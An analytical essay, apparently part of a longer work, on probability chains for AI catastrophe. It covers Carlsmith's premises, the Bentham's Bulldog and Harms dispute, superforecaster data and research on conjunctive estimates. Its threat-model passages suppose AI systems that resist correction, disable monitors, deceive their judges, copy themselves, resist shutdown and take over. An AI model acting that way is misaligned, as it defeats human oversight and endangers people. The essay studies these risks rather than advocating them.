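The dispute returned with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and listed five ways humanity might escape. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a rebuttal that paraphrases the five ways in terms Bentham's Bulldog accepted. Each percentage is conditional on the earlier ways having failed.

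| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Chance that all so far have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find other methods in time, and developers use them | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI frightens people into shutting it down and banning it | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

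Bentham's Bulldog, who considers even a 2.6% risk appalling, knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He pointed out that people can also err by failing to multiply probabilities when an argument has many parts. He explicitly conditioned on the failure of the other stages. He also thought his case differed from Silver's forecast about Trump, because a Trump who had passed the first three stages would very probably pass the rest, whereas an AI that had escaped the earlier safeguards might still fail to kill everyone.

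Harms replied that calling an estimate conditional doesn't make it so, and he looked for places where Bentham's Bulldog had lost track of his own assumptions. His best example concerns the two stages about alignment. The second stage, the search for other methods, assumes that ordinary training has failed. Yet Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism there include directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, which is largely the approach that has just failed. Harms suggested merging the two stages and giving the result 91%, the figure that the two 70% chances imply. Someone who accepts both 70% figures but thinks 91% is too high for "we solve alignment one way or another" is being inconsistent. If the same evidence supports both 70% figures and justifies only 70% for the two stages together, the final risk is 8.6% instead of 2.6%.

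Harms acknowledges in a later note that he had taken "ordinary training" to mean one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Bentham's Bulldog probably meant current methods in general. Harms says that much of his criticism of that stage may therefore not apply. But the double counting gets worse on the broader reading, because even more of the methods listed under the next stage are already assumed to have failed.

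He finds similar overlaps further down the list. A global ban is listed both as a reason nobody might build dangerous AI and as a response to a frightening incident. At the last stage, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an AI might need to run experiments too conspicuous to hide, but by then people have already missed the warning signs or failed to act on them.

Harms then lists routes to catastrophe that are missing from the estimate. A single rogue AI might take humanity hostage even if most systems are safe. People might misuse an obedient system, or gradually lose control through economic competition. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated misuse separately, at 8%, so leaving it out of the 2.6% is not a mistake, though a reader who took 2.6% for the total risk from AI would be badly misled. The single rogue system is a better objection, because in the paraphrase both men accepted, ordinary training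 succeeds if the large majority of powerful systems end up aligned, and that might not be enough to save humanity.

Harms's criticism of moderate probabilities focuses on Bentham's Bulldog's remark that taking "the outside view on each step" (judging each step by general experience instead of by its details) leaves considerable uncertainty about many of the steps. Harms imagines someone who divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each, because 99% sounds reasonable for a year they know nothing about. The product is a 37% chance of survival. The example is useful because it shows that dividing a period into more stages can also make catastrophe look likely. The EA Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a related error, in which someone lists many separate routes to an event, gives each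 a moderate probability and arrives at near certainty. Six independent routes at 10% each give the event a 47% chance.

Harms is open to his own charge in one place. To dispute the 60% chance of a successful shutdown, he lists five things that would have to go right: the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to band together, they have to win, and they have to keep the technology banned more or less permanently. He then cites Bentham's Bulldog's own arithmetic, that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three. But a world that had united against AI and won would be much more likely than most to keep the ban, so 80% may be too low for the last step. Even accepting one in three would raise the final risk only from 2.6% to 4.4%.

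### Form and premises

Readers can check some of these criticisms without knowing anything about AI, because they concern the form of an estimate. It is a mistake to use the same evidence at two stages, to call a stage an escape when catastrophe could still follow it, or to treat the probability of one route as the total. Harms shows that the five-stage estimate makes at least the first of these mistakes.

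Most of the disagreement between Bentham's Bulldog and Harms is over questions that rearranging the stages would not settle. Bentham's Bulldog takes the friendliness of current models as evidence that training works. Harms thinks that no existing model is aligned, and that they look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm when they go wrong. Bentham's Bulldog also expects a disaster to provoke a ban, as Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power, and Harms answers that countries kept running and building reactors. A pessimist could keep all five stages, give the ways of escaping chances of 10%, 10%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and get a risk of 55%.

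The claim that people shy away from extreme probabilities is a hypothesis about psychology and belongs in neither group. It gives a reason to distrust a long list of middling numbers without showing that any of them is wrong. Harms proposes using two stages, that we might not build superintelligence and that it might be fine if we do. This leaves less room for the bias but hides the reasoning in which he found the double counting.

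### Telling a fair list from a padded one

A fair list of stages passes three checks. If any one stage fails, catastrophe by that route must be impossible, or nearly so. Each stage's probability must be estimated assuming the earlier stages are true, without reusing the evidence for them. And if someone merges two neighbouring stages and estimates the probability of the combined stage afresh, it should match the product of the two original probabilities.

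Affordances (A) pass easily, since a system without the means to do vast harm can't do it. Goal persistence (P) is harder to judge. A system that can carry out long and difficult projects must be able to hold an aim for some time, so A implies part of P and should raise its probability. But A doesn't establish whether the aim would survive retraining.

The next two premises, correction-resistance (R) and failed fixing (F), pad the list. Either is enough for correction to fail, so they should be a single stage, "correction fails". Someone who gives R and F even odds and multiplies them gets 25%, but might well give a higher figure if asked directly how often people would fail to correct a capable system that has kept its goal through retraining.

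F also overlaps with P, much as the two alignment stages in Bentham's Bulldog's list overlap. Retraining is one of the main repairs. If P is true because the goal survived an attempt to train it away, that repair has already failed, and F should cover only the others, such as restricting the system's access or withdrawing it. If 50% seemed right for F on its own, it is probably too low at this point in the chain.

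Irreversibility (I) belongs in the list of stages whenever the definition of catastrophe requires it. But its probability should be well above the rate at which ordinary accidents prove irreversible, because so much has already gone wrong by this stage.

With these repairs the chain has four stages. If, for illustration, A and P are 50% each, the failure of correction is 80% and I is 70%, the product is 14%, compared with 3.1% for five stages at 50% each. Someone who thinks the evidence on AI systems puts P at only 5% would get 1.4% from the same four stages. That is even lower than the estimate from the padded five-stage chain, and disputing it requires evidence that bad goals do persist.

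## What happens when forecasters split a question into parts

Yudkowsky's charge is partly a claim about psychology, so experiments could test it. Researchers could ask some people for the probability of an event and others for the probabilities of its stages, then wait to see which group came closer. Nobody can finish that test for AI catastrophe, but the company Good Judgment has done something like the first half by asking superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to review Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, paid $231,000 for the project.

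### The superforecasters' answers

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, each working alone, gave probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. It then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest answers. As in Carlsmith's report, each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

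| Premise | Median, working alone (2022) | Median, May 2023 | Running product of the May medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 67.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 72% |
| Difficulty | 50% | 58% | 42% |
| Damage | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 0.2% |

The group ended up assigning higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. They differ most on damage and disempowerment, where the May medians multiply to 1.25% and Carlsmith's figures to 26%. The group's low figure for the last premise matters less, since replacing their 40% with Carlsmith's 95% only raises the product of all six premises from 0.2% to 0.5%. Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters on that premise because he considers it largely an ethical question.

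The superforecasters also gave a probability for all six premises being true. The median in May 2023 was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This difference alone does not show that the forecasters' overall judgement was five times higher than their judgement of the stages implied, although the multiple-stage fallacy would predict such a gap.

But medians don't multiply in this way. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 20%, and another gives them 20% and 90%. Both products are 18%. If a third forecaster gives both premises 20%, the medians are 20% and 20%, which multiply to 4%, although the median of the three products is 18%. If the third forecaster gives both premises 90% instead, the medians multiply to 81%, and the median of the products is still 18%. All the forecasters are coherent in both cases.

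The 2022 medians, in the table's first column of figures, multiply to 0.9%. If we instead multiply each person's own answers and then take the median, the result is only about 0.14% for the 20 people who gave a number for every premise. So the product of the medians was about six times the median of the individual products in 2022, whereas in May 2023 it was a fifth of the median overall forecast. We can't tell from either gap how any individual reasoned.

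The mean of the 20 products is about 1.5%, and two forecasters, whose products were 16% and 7.8%, account for four-fifths of it. So whether we report 0.14% or 1.5% as the superforecasters' view depends on how much weight we give to the few most worried forecasters.

### Different dates and definitions

Good Judgment also asked, without splitting the question into stages, how likely it is that loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its potential by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. The median answer was 6%, compared with 1% for Carlsmith's chain. The difference looks like more evidence that the stages lowered the estimate.

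However, the two numbers are estimates of different things. The 1% includes the possibility that the technology never becomes feasible. Dividing it by the 80% for feasibility gives roughly 1.25%, which is a fairer comparison but still crude because it combines medians. The 6% also covers another 130 years and any loss of control, including routes that Carlsmith's premises leave out. It is also conditional on AGI existing, while Carlsmith's first premise requires only that his APS systems be possible and affordable. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070, half their figure for the feasibility of APS systems.

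The extra years could explain much of the gap. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a project that brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together, and it found substantial evidence that the two groups disagreed less over longer time horizons. Some of the sceptics may therefore expect trouble to arrive slowly. If so, a question that stops at 2070 will make them look more optimistic than they are.

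Superforecasters also give low figures when they aren't asked to multiply probabilities. In a tournament on threats to humanity, they were asked directly about catastrophes in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median forecast was 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The tournament's AI specialists gave 5% and 12%. The 1% for Carlsmith's chain, which ends in 2070, lies between the superforecasters' two figures. This may be a coincidence, since mass death and permanent disempowerment are different outcomes, but it makes the low figure hard to attribute to the six stages. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument, with incentives to share the best reasons, did not materially change either side's views.

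### Forecasters who departed from their own products

The survey asked the superforecasters whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Their published numbers allow a rough check for the 17 who gave one set of six answers and a single overall figure. For 13 of them, the overall figure is close to the product, probably because they calculated it that way. Their answers can't show whether multiplying lowered anyone's estimate, because they include no independent estimate to compare with the product.

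The other four are more informative, as is one of the reviewers whom Open Philanthropy recruited separately, most of them researchers. Nine of those reviewers gave a number for all six premises, and only one of the nine, Daniel Kokotajlo, reported an overall figure clearly different from the product of those numbers. He had surveyed the research on accurate prediction in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), and he raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern in his review.

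| Forecaster | Product of the six answers | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |

Four of the five put the overall risk above their own product. This is some evidence that people who don't simply accept the product tend to find it too low. But five people is a tiny sample, and they could be wrong about the product.

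The two largest gaps probably have a different explanation. The probability that six premises are all true can't exceed the conditional probability of any one of them. Expert 9 broke this rule by giving 15% overall and only 10% for the last premise. Expert 4 gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises, which multiply to about 0.02%, so their overall figure of 5% would be far too high even if the first three premises were certain. Both experts may have given an overall figure for AI risk in general, including other routes to catastrophe. Or they may have answered the later questions without assuming the earlier premises, which would be an extreme version of the mistake Yudkowsky described and would make the product of their answers far too low.

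The superforecasters showed less sign of the other habit he described, the reluctance to use probabilities near 100%. Seven of the 21 gave at least 95% to the incentives premise, and nine gave at least 95% to the final premise. One forecaster gave 100% to both difficulty and damage, and another gave 0.001% to damage. At least in this group, the low totals mostly come from people who sincerely thought one or two of the later premises were very unlikely.

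### Correlations between reviewers

People who find one of Carlsmith's premises likely also tend to find the others likely. Among the reviewers Open Philanthropy recruited, answers were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 possible pairs of his six premises. (The correlations were calculated using log-odds, a scale that spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1.) If each sign were an independent coin flip, 13 or more positives would come up 0.4% of the time.

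The person who made this calculation warned readers to put almost no trust in it. The 15 correlations aren't independent, because they all come from the same dozen or so people. He also admitted that he might not have published the result if it had gone against his hypothesis. He left out one reviewer who had given no usable numbers for some premises.

The treatment of Soares is also a problem. He gave probabilities for three premises instead of six, so the calculation split each of his two 95% figures into equal factors, which gave him five answers of about 97% or 98%. One very pessimistic person with high answers for every premise can create a positive correlation almost on their own. Without Soares, only 10 of the 15 correlations are positive, and 15 coin flips would give at least 10 heads about 15% of the time.

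A positive correlation might still be real. Someone who expects AI to improve in sudden jumps has reason to expect both that alignment will be hard and that a misaligned system could take over before people react. Someone who thinks competitive pressure usually outweighs caution should expect both strong incentives to build the systems and careless deployment. Still, people's answers can be correlated even when the premises aren't, for example because some people are gloomier than others. And because the reviewers' answers were already conditional, the correlation doesn't show that any reviewer forgot to condition.

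The correlation does matter when someone combines the reviewers' answers. Suppose one reviewer gives two premises 90% each, another gives them 10% each, and we think either might be right. Averaging the answers to each premise gives 50% and 50%, for a product of 25%. But the first reviewer's joint probability is 81% and the second's is 1%, which average to 41%. Averaging first makes the result too low because it ignores the fact that the same reviewer is pessimistic about both premises. Multiplying each reviewer's answers before averaging avoids this error.

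### Experiments on "and" and "or"

Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge compound events, and their best-known result points against Yudkowsky's claim. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, offered people bets on simple, conjunctive and disjunctive events. Farnam Street's *Mental Model* gives a version with marbles, in which the player puts each marble back before drawing again:

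- draw one red marble from a bag that is half red (50%);
- draw seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red (0.9⁷, or 48%);
- draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red (1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%).

People most often rank seven reds in a row as the most likely and at least one red in seven tries as the least likely, the reverse of the correct order. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed this to anchoring. People start from the probability of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't move far enough from it, so they overestimate the probability of conjunctions and underestimate that of disjunctions.

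Applied to AI, this suggests that anyone who judges a five-stage catastrophe at a glance will tend to overestimate its probability. If each stage has a probability of 80%, the probability of all five is 33%, and an anchored guess will fall between 33% and 80%. Multiplying the stage probabilities removes this error. But if several separate routes lead to catastrophe, anyone judging at a glance will underestimate the total risk. Tversky and Kahneman's own example was a nuclear reactor, which can fail if any one of its essential components does.

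These experiments can't settle the dispute over stages, however. Participants knew the probability of each draw but combined the probabilities wrongly, and a forecaster who multiplies has no trouble with that step. The complaint about Silver and Carlsmith was that they chose the wrong inputs, which participants couldn't do because they knew what was in the bag. The three marble bets are also so close in probability that ranking them wrongly shows little about the size of the error.

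Tversky and Kahneman's later work is more relevant to the question of AI. It concerns the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging "X and Y" more probable than X alone. In their most famous problem, Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Farnam Street quotes Kahneman's report that 85% to 95% of undergraduates at several major universities thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

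Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe asking analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the typical estimate was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

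A detailed story about AI could have the same effect. A reader who learns how a system might deceive its judges, copy itself and resist shutdown may find catastrophe more probable than one who hears the bare claim, even though every added detail is one more thing that must happen. The effect also raises estimates of survival when the detailed story is about how people escape.

### Missing branches and unpacked alternatives

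Two other findings also support the charge. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, such as a weak battery or a fault in the fuel system. People estimated how often each branch would be the cause, including a branch for "all other problems". Some saw a version with several major branches missing. They gave 14% to "all other problems", but would have needed to give about 47% to match the estimates of people who saw the full diagram. Experienced mechanics also adjusted too little for the missing branches.

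Carlsmith's premises describe one main route to catastrophe, and he allowed one or two percentage points for other routes. If he underestimated them by the same proportion as the people looking at the car diagram, the allowance should be about three to seven points. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion, but an error in that direction is plausible. When a list of safeguards is incomplete, the same bias leads readers to overestimate the risk, because they give too little weight to the missing ways in which people might stop a dangerous AI.

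Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) found a related effect in *Support Theory*. They asked students to estimate the probabilities of different causes of a randomly chosen death. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave it 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. Splitting a category into parts makes people think of cases they would otherwise have overlooked, so the total goes up.

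The estimated risk of AI catastrophe therefore depends on which outcome the writer unpacks. A list of routes to disaster (a rogue system, a misused one, a gradual loss of control) will raise the estimate, while Bentham's Bulldog's list of five ways to escape will lower it. A list of the stages a route requires is also a list of escapes, because the route doesn't lead to catastrophe if any stage fails. Someone who writes out six stages has unpacked "no catastrophe" into six alternatives, so on Tversky and Koehler's findings the total probability they give it should rise.

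This is probably the best experimental evidence that stage lists produce estimates that are too low, but it is indirect. The students judged alternatives whose probabilities add up, whereas Carlsmith's readers judge conditional probabilities and multiply them. Unpacking can also correct a mistake. If people had forgotten several ways catastrophe might fail to happen, the lower estimate would be the better one.

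### Whether splitting improves accuracy

In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong compared people's direct estimates of quantities with estimates they built by multiplying parts. Splitting the question improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. For more ordinary quantities, it often made the estimates worse. AI catastrophe is also very uncertain, but the researchers could look up the quantities in their study, and people knew something about the parts. So it isn't clear that the result extends to conditional probabilities about systems nobody has built.

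Forecasting tournaments provide weaker evidence for splitting questions. The Good Judgment Project, the research team the company grew out of, claimed that its best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of four rival teams. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the project's top forecasters broke hard questions into smaller parts. But they also had talent, training and teammates, so we can't tell from the tournament how much the splitting contributed. The project's questions were also about events soon enough for researchers to score the answers, so a good record on them is weaker evidence that forecasts about 2070 will be accurate.

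A different kind of splitting avoids one of the problems with a chain. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three skilled general forecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction both if the event happened and if it didn't. For an event C and extinction U:

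P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Multiplying the probabilities along a chain of premises gives only the probability that catastrophe happens by that route, so the product is a lower bound on the total probability. Writing down the probability of catastrophe by other routes as well forces the forecaster to consider them.

McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative the questions were, meaning how much a forecaster could expect the answer to change their estimate of extinction risk. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This figure is rough because there were only eight forecasters, and the researchers didn't test accuracy. They also found weak evidence that superforecasters learn more from questions about concrete harm than from those about alignment. This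 fits the Good Judgment results, in which superforecasters readily granted that alignment would be difficult but doubted that great damage and disempowerment would follow.

The evidence supports several warnings about splitting a question into parts, but not Yudkowsky's general rule against it. People neglect missing routes, listing ways to escape makes escape look more likely, and some forecasters seem to answer conditional questions as if they were unconditional. Each of these errors lowers the estimate from a chain like Carlsmith's. However, people who judge a chain of events as a whole tend to overestimate its probability, and a vivid story makes them overestimate it more. When a direct estimate is higher than the product of the stages, the error may therefore be in either one.

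To show that stage-by-stage forecasts are systematically too low, someone would have to collect many of them for events whose outcomes are now known, and find that the events happened more often than the multiplied probabilities implied. Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination is one such case. Until there are many more, a forecaster has no basis for doubling or tripling a product just because it came from six stages.

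## How dependence between premises changes the result

When premises tend to be true together, multiplying their overall probabilities gives too low a result, which is a sound reason to raise it. Carlsmith's method avoids this error in principle, because each of his percentages is conditional on the earlier premises being true. But people often judge premises separately, giving one probability for affordances (A) and another for correction-resistance (R) without assuming either when they judge the other. Those two figures only limit the probability that both premises are true to a range, which can be very wide.

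### The limits on a conjunction

The top of the range is the smallest of the separate probabilities, since all the premises can't hold more often than the least likely one does. The bottom comes from adding up doubts. Adams and Levine, writing on probability in deductive logic, define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false. They state a theorem that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. For premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the doubts add up to n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). Subtracting this from 1 gives the lower limit:

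p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all n premises hold) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

Five premises that are each 90% likely to hold will each fail in ten of 100 equally likely futures. If no two fail in the same future, one premise fails in each of 50 futures and all five hold in the other 50. If all five fail in the same ten futures, they all hold in the other 90. The probability that all five hold is therefore between 50% and 90%, and it is 59% if the premises are independent.

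| Each of five premises | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 95.1% | 99% |

Dependence between the premises matters little when they are all nearly certain, but it matters a great deal at the middling probabilities people usually give them. If each of the five premises has a 50% probability, the chance of catastrophe by this route could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

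Even if each premise in a long list is very probable, the premises can be unlikely to all be true. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, but the chance that they all lose is zero. Treating the tickets as independent would put that chance at 37%.

The probability of a disjunction is at least the largest of the separate probabilities and at most their sum, or 100% if the sum is larger. If five routes to catastrophe have a 10% probability each, the probability that at least one leads to catastrophe is between 10% and 50%. If the routes are independent, it is 41%, which is close to the top of the range.

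### A common cause, worked in full

A common cause is a single fact that makes several premises more likely. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. In a dangerous world, each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true, and in a safe world, each has a 10% chance. Within each kind of world, the premises are independent.

Someone who asks about any one premise gets an unremarkable answer:

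0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The probability that all five hold is the average of the two products:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.5 × 0.59049 + 0.5 × 0.00001 = 0.295

That is 29.5%, compared with 3.1% for five independent premises at 50%. Nearly all of it comes from the dangerous worlds.

The probability that at least one premise holds is 1 minus the probability that none does. Each premise fails 10% of the time in a dangerous world and 90% of the time in a safe one, so the calculation is:

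1 − (0.5 × 0.1⁵ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵) = 0.705

Independence would give 96.9%.

The common cause doesn't change the average number of true premises, which is two and a half, but it makes high and low counts more common. Without it, two or three premises are true 62.5% of the time. With it, this happens only 8.1% of the time, because most dangerous worlds have four or five true premises and most safe worlds have one or none.

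If the probability of each premise stays the same, positive dependence between premises strengthens an argument that needs all of them and weakens one that needs only one. This is a problem for anyone who argues both that AI could cause catastrophe in many separate ways and that the same underlying facts drive all of them, because the second claim is a reason to put the total probability of catastrophe lower than if the routes were independent.

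The lesson applies only to dependence itself. Evidence that the cause is present strengthens both conjunctive and disjunctive arguments. If we discovered that we were in a dangerous world, the chance that all five premises are true would rise to 59%, and the chance that at least one is true would rise to 99.999%.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly the cause moves the premises:

| Chance of each premise in dangerous and safe worlds | All five hold | At least one holds |
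|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 60% and 40% | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| 70% and 30% | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| 80% and 20% | 16.4% | 83.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 50% |

A weak common cause barely changes the result, so a correlation between two premises is not much of an objection to a low estimate unless the correlation is strong.

The chain rule gives the same 29.5%. The first premise has a probability of 50%. If it is true, the probability of a dangerous world rises from 50% to 90%, so the second premise has a probability of 82%. If both are true, the probability of a dangerous world rises to about 99%, and the remaining three premises have probabilities of 89%, 90% and 90%, each given the premises before it. Soares argues similarly in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that a future which gets through the first stage or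 two probably contains some underlying force that makes the later stages likely as well. A forecaster who gives the conditional probabilities correctly has already allowed for this common cause and shouldn't correct for it again.

An argument can also contain both "and" and "or". If either correction-resistance (R) or failed fixing (F) is enough, the structure is A and P and (R or F) and I, where P is goal persistence and I is irreversibility. If the premises are independent and each has a probability of 50%, the probability of the whole conjunction is 9.4%. The common cause lowers the probability of "R or F" from 75% to 59%, but it raises the probability of the whole conjunction to 36%, because it makes the conditions joined by "and" more likely to hold together, which outweighs the drop in "R or F".

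### What could move several premises at once

The example assumes that one cause moves all five premises equally. Real candidates are less tidy.

Very high capability clearly raises A. It probably raises R and I too, since a more capable system is better able to prevent both correction and recovery. Soares thinks these could arrive almost together. He argues that a small gain in the quality of a system's thinking might take it from harmless to unstoppable, because a design for tiny self-copying machines that is 90% complete doesn't do 90% of what the finished design would do. Carlsmith replied that technologies often improve gradually even when the line between working and not working seems sharp. For example, the first powered planes flew only hundreds of feet. He was more impressed by Soares's example that 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers can achieve things that a million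 hours from six-year-olds can't.

Capability has a less certain effect on P. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that very capable systems will plan in narrow, brittle ways that don't carry over to new situations. His example is AlphaStar, an AI that carries out clever plans in the computer game *StarCraft* but wouldn't plan strategically anywhere else. If advanced systems are like this, A could be true while P and R are false. Soares agrees that finding a safe way to do powerful engineering with such systems would be extremely valuable, but he doesn't expect it to be feasible.

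Fast progress mainly raises F, by leaving less time for repairs. Soares thinks people will fail at alignment if it takes longer than the gap between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one, even if alignment isn't uniquely difficult. Carlsmith expects that gap to include years in which researchers can learn from systems similar to the dangerous ones. He also expects regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology to delay deployment. Rapid progress could also raise A and I, if a system gained great reach before anyone had built defences. But there is no obvious reason why speed alone would make a system hold on to a proxy.

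Weak institutions could raise or lower F, while making it more likely that people give AI systems access they shouldn't have. In Soares's example of how F could rise, developers discover that a system is drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans stop appearing, which hides the problem without removing it. Carlsmith thinks something so blatant would cause much more alarm. He also points out that some kinds of incompetence help, such as excessive suspicion of a new technology or a fierce backlash to a small accident. A badly run society might quickly impose a crude ban even if it is poor at careful repairs.

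If alignment is hard, training will often fail to remove a bad goal (P), the system is more likely to resist correction (R), and a patch is more likely to move the gaming elsewhere (F). That difficulty doesn't give a system more reach (A), and it might even lower A if developers who can't make their systems reliable decide not to connect them to anything important.

| Candidate cause | Premises it would probably raise | Premises where the effect is unclear |
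|---|---|---|
| Very high capability | A, R, I | P, F |
| Fast progress | A, F, I | P, R |
| Weak institutions | A, I | P, R, F |
| Hard alignment | P, R, F | A, I |

None of the four clearly raises all five premises, so 29.5% is an extreme case. If the cause moved only three premises between 90% and 10%, and the other two stayed at 50%, the probability of all five would be 9.1%. If there were instead two unrelated causes, with capability moving A and I and alignment difficulty moving P, R and F, the probability would be 0.41 × 0.365, or 15%. This is about five times the result under independence and half the result when a single cause moves all five premises.

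### When one premise makes another less likely

R may make F less likely when the resistance is visible. If a system openly disables a monitor, its developers learn that something is wrong and have a strong reason to pay for a repair.

Suppose R and F each have a probability of 50%, as in the earlier table on the correction stage, but F's probability is 30% if R holds and 70% if it doesn't. If the argument requires both, its probability at this stage is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%, down from 25% under independence. If either is enough, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.15 = 85%, up from 75%. Negative dependence like this has the opposite effects to positive dependence.

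The 85% depends on the assumption that any resistance succeeds. If alarmed people can overcome it, R is no longer sufficient by itself, and visible resistance from a fairly weak system could lower the total risk. Hidden resistance, by contrast, makes the fault harder to notice, so R then makes F more likely. We can't say whether R and F are positively or negatively dependent without knowing how visible the resistance would be.

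Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about a larger version of this effect, in which an early disaster leads people to take AI risk seriously. Soares doubted that it would. He described the coronavirus as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that governments still wouldn't stop gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He argued that only a few academics defend that research, whereas businesses with enormous sums at stake will defend AI. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but he thought a sufficiently vivid disaster would be different. He imagined a rogue AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before governments regained control by shutting down the internet. After that, he could easily picture research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres.

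Soares accepted that such a disaster might change people's minds, but he thought it very unlikely to happen, because in his view an AI capable of great damage is only slightly less capable than one that could kill everyone. Their main disagreement about warnings was therefore over how many we will get. If Soares is right, the negative dependence is real but will rarely take effect.

Negative dependence is also more limited than positive dependence, because five premises can all be true or false together but can't all be opposites of one another. If P is true exactly when A is false, and R is true exactly when P is false, then A and R always have the same truth value.

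### Dependence in the world and in beliefs

Evidence about one premise can change how confident someone should be in another, even when the two aren't linked in the world. Suppose an old map shows two bridges on different rivers. Losing one bridge has no effect on the other, but a traveller who finds the first one gone should be less confident that the second is still standing, because both beliefs rest on the same map.

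When Carlsmith remarked that the difficulty of alignment seems unrelated to AI's timing or society's response, he was talking about how the facts themselves are related. He did allow a link through the reliability of people such as Yudkowsky, but that link is between our beliefs about those facts.

Both kinds of dependence affect the probability of a conjunction in the same way. If half of our uncertainty is about whether the pessimists are generally right, the arithmetic is the same as for dangerous and safe worlds. The difference matters when we decide what to do. If weak institutions make several premises more likely, strengthening those institutions makes all of those premises less likely. But if the arrival date of AI and the difficulty of alignment are linked only because one group of people has views on both, changing when AI arrives would not make alignment easier.

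The exact wording of a premise also affects whether it depends on another. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AI of this kind arrived after 2070. This is compatible with Carlsmith's remark, because a problem's difficulty may have nothing to do with the date, while the chance of solving it *in time* depends on both the difficulty and the date. Of the similar premises "alignment is hard" and "people fail to align the system before someone deploys it", only the second is linked to timing in the world.

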